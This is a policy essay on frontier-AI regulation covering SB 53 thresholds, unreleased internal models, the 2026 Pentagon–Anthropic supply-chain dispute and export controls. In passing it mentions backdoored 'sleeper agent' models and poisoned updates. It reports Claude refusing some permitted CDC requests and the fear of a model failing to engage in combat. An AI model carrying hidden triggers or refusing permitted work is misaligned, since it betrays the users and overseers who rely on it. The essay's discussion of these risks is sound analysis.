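SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a developer can find out before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold gives developers advance notice, but outsiders have trouble verifying who meets it because labs rarely publish their compute figures. Anyone can look up a listed company's revenue, but a fast-growing lab may not know before training how much it will earn.

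The department can only advise, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations unless the legislature acts. New York and Illinois have the same weakness and start later. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) provides for recommended updates from 2029. In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold directly when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated.

According to Bullock and colleagues, an agency can act faster than a legislature and often has more expertise, but a definition in a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. The final version of SB 1047 used both approaches. From 2027 an agency could have reset the compute threshold, while the $100 million minimum would have stayed in the statute.

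Limits on how the agency can change the threshold also protect labs from an official who wants to target a particular firm. For example, a statute could let the agency move the threshold once a year, within a fixed range and with six months' notice. Alternatively, the statute could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The threshold would then follow the frontier automatically, but it would fail California's requirement of advance notice, since no lab knows what its rivals are about to train.

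### Models that never leave the lab

The EU's rules don't cover Birch because it has no customers. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* notes. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

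The state laws go further, because a firm becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model. But the firm must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving a model to an outside partner mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A large developer's framework and its regular risk summaries to the state, however, must cover purely internal models.

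None of those duties for large developers applies to Birch, because it has no revenue. It must report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws don't cover it. Yet people who worry about coups have most reason to fear firms like Birch, where only a few insiders can use a very capable model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold and Anthropic's proposal would both cover Birch. Anthropic's proposal would require public risk reports every six months, including on any internal model substantially riskier than the ones the lab offers to customers. The lab would make that comparison itself, so an outside evaluator should see all the lab's internal models, including those it leaves out of the reports.

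The states could close most of the gap with a short amendment that counts a frontier developer as large if it has $500 million in revenue or spends $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic already meets the revenue threshold, so the amendment would burden only its newer rivals. But it would newly cover only rivals that spend at least $1 billion a year on research, and they can afford to write a report every three months.

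## How to tell a public reason from hostility or rivalry

A legislature can draw a careful line around frontier labs, and an official can still use the law to settle a score with one of them. An order that names a single company can also have a sound reason, as Congress had when it took control of Richard Nixon's tapes. Officials seldom admit to spite, so outsiders have to judge from what the government did, whom it spared and when it gathered its evidence. Four checks help:

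1. Would the government apply the rule to a rival with the same traits?
2. Did it have its evidence on record before it decided?
3. Does the burden match the danger it named?
4. Did it give the company notice, reasons and a way to contest the decision?

An official who sincerely fears a danger will fear it at every company that presents it, so more lenient treatment of a rival that poses the same danger can reveal favoritism. It also matters whether officials had their evidence before they decided, because those who look for it afterwards can usually find some. A burden much heavier than the danger requires suggests an unstated aim. Giving the company notice and reasons makes spite harder to hide and also exposes honest mistakes.

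A government with a legitimate reason can still fail a check, because an emergency may force it to act before giving notice, or only one company may present the danger. A hostile official can also pass a check by having lawyers prepare the expected records and letters. Paperwork is less effective at hiding that the government spared a rival of the targeted company or imposed an excessive burden. Two federal actions against Anthropic in 2026 show how the checks work.

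### The contract dispute

American defense agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon demanded a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

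Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. The Pentagon held that the law and elected leaders set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should have no veto. Its demand applied to other AI suppliers as well. In a memorandum of January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

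On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, in a post that called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and ordered the designation. He also barred anyone who does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3 he signed formal determinations under two statutes.

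Anthropic had to sue twice. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the newer statute go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge under the older statute and the complaints about the two posts went to Rita Lin, a trial judge in California.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not merely that it could have.

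Lin's best evidence of motive was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the dispute became public, although Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years.

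The government's other actions also didn't fit its explanation. A company that Hegseth could commandeer as essential to national security is unlikely to also be a threat to it. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here". By April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without public comment. It added that officials seeking revenge would have stopped negotiating after Amodei's public statements. Lin thought the continued talks were evidence of retaliation, because they suggested that officials would happily have signed a deal in private after making an example of the company in public. She also found a problem with the claim that the refusal had created the risk. Government lawyers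 had written that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said, in which case signing the contract would not have removed the risk.

Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then argued that Anthropic might instead deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do that. Anthropic differed from them in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

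The older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not open disagreements over contract terms. The statute also requires the Secretary to find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to tell Congress which measures he considered. Hegseth stated that no such measure was available but did not discuss any alternatives. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commerce with Anthropic.

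The ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the President's directive violated the separation of powers. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court took that uncertainty much more seriously.

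### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading the supplier's intentions don't matter, and Anthropic exercises a form of control when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

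Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that Claude had already refused some government users' requests. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Because Anthropic could enforce its contract limits through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reports.

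This argument is better than the one about sabotage because it doesn't depend on anyone at Anthropic meaning harm. Suppose a crew relies on Claude to help intercept missiles, and the model hesitates because the situation resembles the autonomous warfare it was trained to avoid. The crew would be in danger whatever Anthropic intended. The argument's weak point is the evidence that this would happen. In an incident Lin describes, Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the refusals when it learned of them.

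The majority found no connection between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had given it a large contract anyway. After Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 calling for safeguards on AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating, and it acted only when the talks broke down. Reason quotes Katsas on Hegseth's insults. He writes that such rhetoric is seldom a sound basis for judging whether an official action is lawful, and that Hegseth's post, "for all its flourishes", was about Anthropic's refusal to sign.

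The court was also wary of having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during active fighting. It weighed that concern against the financial harm to one company when it refused in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor who disagrees with the Secretary must give in or risk being labeled a national security threat. Her own reading of the act meant she did not need to decide the free speech question.

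Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) shares her worry and asks whether a cloud company would become a supply chain risk by saying it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills. A defender of the ruling could reply that courts can tell an ordinary billing clause from a limit on weapons, but the majority's definition of "manipulate" doesn't obviously help them make that distinction.

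Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from work on defense contracts, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the wider bans.

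### Why the two courts disagreed

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts under review | Both posts and the designation under § 3252 | The designation under the 2018 act |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What caused the designation | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Unlawful, since the government showed no urgency | Excusable in wartime, and harmless |

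The wording of the statutes explains why the courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about motive, since they were looking at the same events.

Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a criticism, so the timing of the punishment, a day later, can't show which provoked it. Anthropic had gone unpunished for months while it criticised military uses of AI, as the majority stressed, and refused the term in private, as Lin stressed. Neither fact is strong evidence of the motive, because Hegseth's deadline fell on February 27 and could have triggered the designation whether he was responding to the refusal or the criticism.

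The breadth of the government's response is better evidence of its motive. Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term explains why the Pentagon would remove Claude from its own systems. It doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, or why the Federal Housing Finance Agency should drop it. Those measures look like punishment. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower designation, so the two outcomes are compatible, although the two explanations of why Hegseth acted cannot both be right.

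### The designation under the four checks

The January memorandum is the best evidence that Hegseth would have treated a rival the same way, since it made the contract term a general requirement. But it didn't say that he would call a company a security threat for refusing. The technical case against Anthropic also applies to its rivals. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, and other labs also train theirs to refuse some requests. Hegseth's treatment of a lab that quietly refused the same term would settle the matter, but there seems to have been no such lab.

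The Pentagon's analysis came after its decision. On February 27, Hegseth announced a decision he called final. Michael's memo is dated March 2, the next business day. The only earlier document in the file that supports the designation is a contractor's due-diligence report from February 26, which Lin found contained no evidence of the alleged risks. Some of the incidents that the D.C. Circuit relied on happened before the decision, so the Pentagon could have analysed them first.

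Excluding Claude from weapons systems is a proportionate response to the fear that a model might fail in combat, but banning all commerce between Anthropic and military suppliers goes further than that fear justifies. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon could also have let the contract end and bought from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition.

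Anthropic received no notice of the case against it before the designation and learned the factual basis only through its lawsuit. It could ask the Pentagon to reconsider, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on June 3 (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit inferred that an earlier hearing would have made no difference. That reasoning is uncomfortable because it makes it easier to excuse officials for not listening when they are less open-minded. The war with Iran, which began within days of the dispute, gave the majority a better reason. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out, so it could probably have taken a week to hear the company's answer.

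The bans on federal use and on private commerce therefore fail all four checks. The narrower exclusion has a public reason that a fair-minded official could hold, but the Pentagon followed a poor procedure and attached a label that the reason doesn't support. If the Pentagon had simply declined to renew the contract, Anthropic would have had little reason to complain.

### The export-control letter of June 12

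On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, but every user lost access to the models, including Americans. Labs have trouble checking a customer's nationality online, and American law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States as an export. The department withdrew the letter on June 30.

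The test results for the Mythos models show that the danger was real. An official who had learned that a hostile intelligence service was about to exploit the new models would have been right to act within hours and explain later.

Two weeks later, the government treated OpenAI more gently, only asking it to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Perhaps a request is enough for a model that is still in the lab, whereas customers were already using Anthropic's models. That would justify moving faster against Anthropic, but the department could still have asked first. The two companies' recent history with the administration makes the difference look worse, though it doesn't prove what motivated the officials who wrote the letter.

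The government also acted before it had a standard. The President's order of June 2 allowed 60 days to set a classified threshold, and the letter came on the tenth day. Officials may have had other evidence, such as intelligence reports, but they could not have shown that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold, because it did not yet exist.

A measure against foreign misuse that also cuts off American hospitals and software companies is too broad unless nothing narrower would work. The department could have let Anthropic keep serving customers whose identities it had already verified. The measure's benefit was also limited because foreign users could soon download GLM-5.2 instead.

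Anthropic had weaker legal protection against the export restrictions than against the Pentagon. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules on public notice and judicial review, so a company that objects may have to rely on a constitutional claim. The informal negotiations that ended the restrictions may have solved the problem quickly, but outsiders couldn't tell from them whether the danger had passed, the company had improved its safeguards, or it had given up something unrelated.

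The June letter fits Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman's complaint that "presidential regulation" is less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Rivals can't learn from a letter to one company which property of a model they should avoid. Voters can remove members of Congress for their recorded votes for a statute, but no legislator had to defend this restriction. A customer that moved its work to another model on June 12 could have had a reason to move it back on June 30.

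The best defense of presidential regulation is that Congress had passed no statute on frontier models, so the administration could either use a law written for chips and encryption or do nothing. But a statute could also let officials act quickly. Congress could allow short emergency suspensions that only a judge could extend, and require officials to act on published grounds, give the company written reasons and send a copy to a congressional committee. These rules would hardly hinder an official with a real emergency, but an official with a grudge would have to put a false reason in writing and defend it within the week.

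### What the race with China justifies

Rivalry between states is harder to judge than a grudge against a company, because a government is supposed to favor its own country. Some American officials and lobbyists cite the race with China to justify restrictions, such as limits on chip exports, intended to keep China behind. Others cite it to argue that American labs should face few rules so that they stay ahead. Sacks makes the second argument when he describes models waiting in line for approval while China advances.

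The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the second argument "the Regulation Sacrifice" in "Mutually Assured Deregulation" (2025). He means the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules, because it will then dominate AI. Abiri thinks this belief rests on three false promises:

- A lasting lead. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would give up its protections for an advantage that soon disappears.
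- Faster innovation. In his view clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and environmental standards helped to create Tesla and its Chinese competitor BYD.
- Greater security. Unregulated models could give adversaries tools for propaganda, spread the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually escape control.

If each country removes its rules because the other might, both end up less safe. Abiri concludes that they have to cooperate.

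A defender of the race argument can answer that even a short lead gives a country time to prepare its defenses. The lead might also grow if AI speeds up AI research, so a small delay at the start could become a large one. Percentages on a test are also a poor measure of a lead, as the discussion of Epoch AI's index showed. Cooperation requires each side to check on the other, and if China secretly broke an agreement, the United States would have slowed down and gained nothing in return.

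Both arguments are too general, because rules vary widely in how much they slow a lab. If reporting duties reduced a lab's pace by 1 percent, it would lose less than four days a year, compared with an average American lead of about seven months. If a lab had to wait 90 days before using each new model for research, and had two such models a year, the waits could add up to almost six months. The lab would lose less time than that because it could do other work while it waited. The race is therefore a serious objection to long compulsory pauses, but only a weak objection to disclosure rules.

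The AI race with China is a reason in favor of some rules, such as a duty to protect model weights from spies. Chinese developers also face rules. Since 2023, China has required many public chatbot services to pass a security assessment, although it focuses mainly on political content.

The first check also applies to people who cite the race with China. Someone who opposes a reporting duty because it would slow American labs should also have opposed the Pentagon's measures, which could have cost one of the leading labs billions of dollars. If they object only to the duty, which they already disliked, China is probably not their real reason.

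### When foreign control matters

A foreign government's control over a developer is relevant if it lets that government do harm it otherwise couldn't. When someone uses a chatbot that runs on servers in China, the Chinese government may be able to make the company hand over the conversation, change the answers or cut off the service. The Supreme Court relied on a danger of this kind when it upheld the law against TikTok.

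Most of that control disappears when an American company downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. But the developer could have trained a hidden behavior into the model before publishing it, like the one in *Sleeper Agents* that survived safety training. That risk is a good reason to keep untested foreign weights out of power stations and military systems, but a poor reason to stop a museum from using them to translate its brochures. A disloyal employee at an American lab could plant the same behavior, so models for critical systems need testing wherever they come from.

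If officials can't say what a connection to China lets anyone do, they are using "Chinese" only as a label. They would be doing this if they banned every model with a Chinese engineer on its team, or if they banned cheap Chinese models for all purposes when their real aim was to protect American labs' prices. A government may decide to protect an industry from foreign competition, but it should defend that decision as trade policy and let customers see what it costs them.

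Foreign companies can also be entitled to a fair procedure. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled in the case of Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". According to Lin, the court held that the Pentagon should have notified Hesai before listing it, disclosed its unclassified evidence and allowed a written reply. The label stayed in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. Five weeks later, the same court excused the lack of advance notice to Anthropic. The war may justify the difference, but Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling conflicts with the court's earlier due process decisions.

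Other countries can apply the same reasoning to the United States. After the June letter, a German hospital that relied on Claude had good evidence that Washington could cut off its access overnight. A German rule requiring hospitals to keep a backup that no foreign government can switch off would respond to a real trait of American suppliers, while a rule against American software in general would not.

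### Public fear and public support

Americans distrust both AI companies and the government that would regulate them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. In addition, 58 percent of the public and 56 percent of the AI experts surveyed worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

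Two other questions from 2025 show how much the wording matters. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Half were more concerned, 10 percent were more excited, and 38 percent were equally both. This question measures people's mood about AI and doesn't mention law. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked people to choose whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9 percent chose faster development.

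The Gallup result is better evidence of support for regulation because the question included a downside. It still doesn't show that people want special duties for frontier labs, because someone could choose "rules" while thinking of a bank's chatbot or a leaked medical record. To find out, a pollster would have to describe a specific duty and its downsides, then ask whether it should apply to a few AI labs or to all software companies. These surveys also predate the hacking incidents and legal battles of 2026, so opinion may have shifted.

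Public support gives a legislature authority to decide questions that experts can't settle for everyone else. Tests may show that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, but they can't show whether better medicine justifies that risk. Voters can reasonably accept or reject it. They can also prefer slower change for its own sake, and a government can legitimately carry out that preference through general and public rules.

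Public fear is much weaker evidence of danger. In Pew's survey, 64 percent of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39 percent of the experts. The public may turn out to be right, but employment records, not the poll, will show whether it is. Most people cannot observe whether a model can help make a virus. Their reports of what happens to them directly, such as a chatbot giving their child dangerous advice, are better evidence, and a regulator should collect them as it would reports of a drug's side effects.

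City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center (1985) concerned a Texas city that required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for hospitals or nursing homes. The city refused to grant the permit, partly because the neighbors were afraid. The Supreme Court held that their fear could not justify the refusal unless the home posed a danger that hospitals and nursing homes did not. AI labs are much more powerful than the home's residents and need less protection from prejudice, but a legislature could easily make the same mistake with any unpopular industry.

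A legislator whose constituents fear AI has good reason to hold hearings and fund independent tests. If the tests find little added danger, she may still vote to slow the technology down because her constituents want that. She should then give that reason openly, and the law should cover every developer that sets the pace, including those her constituents like.
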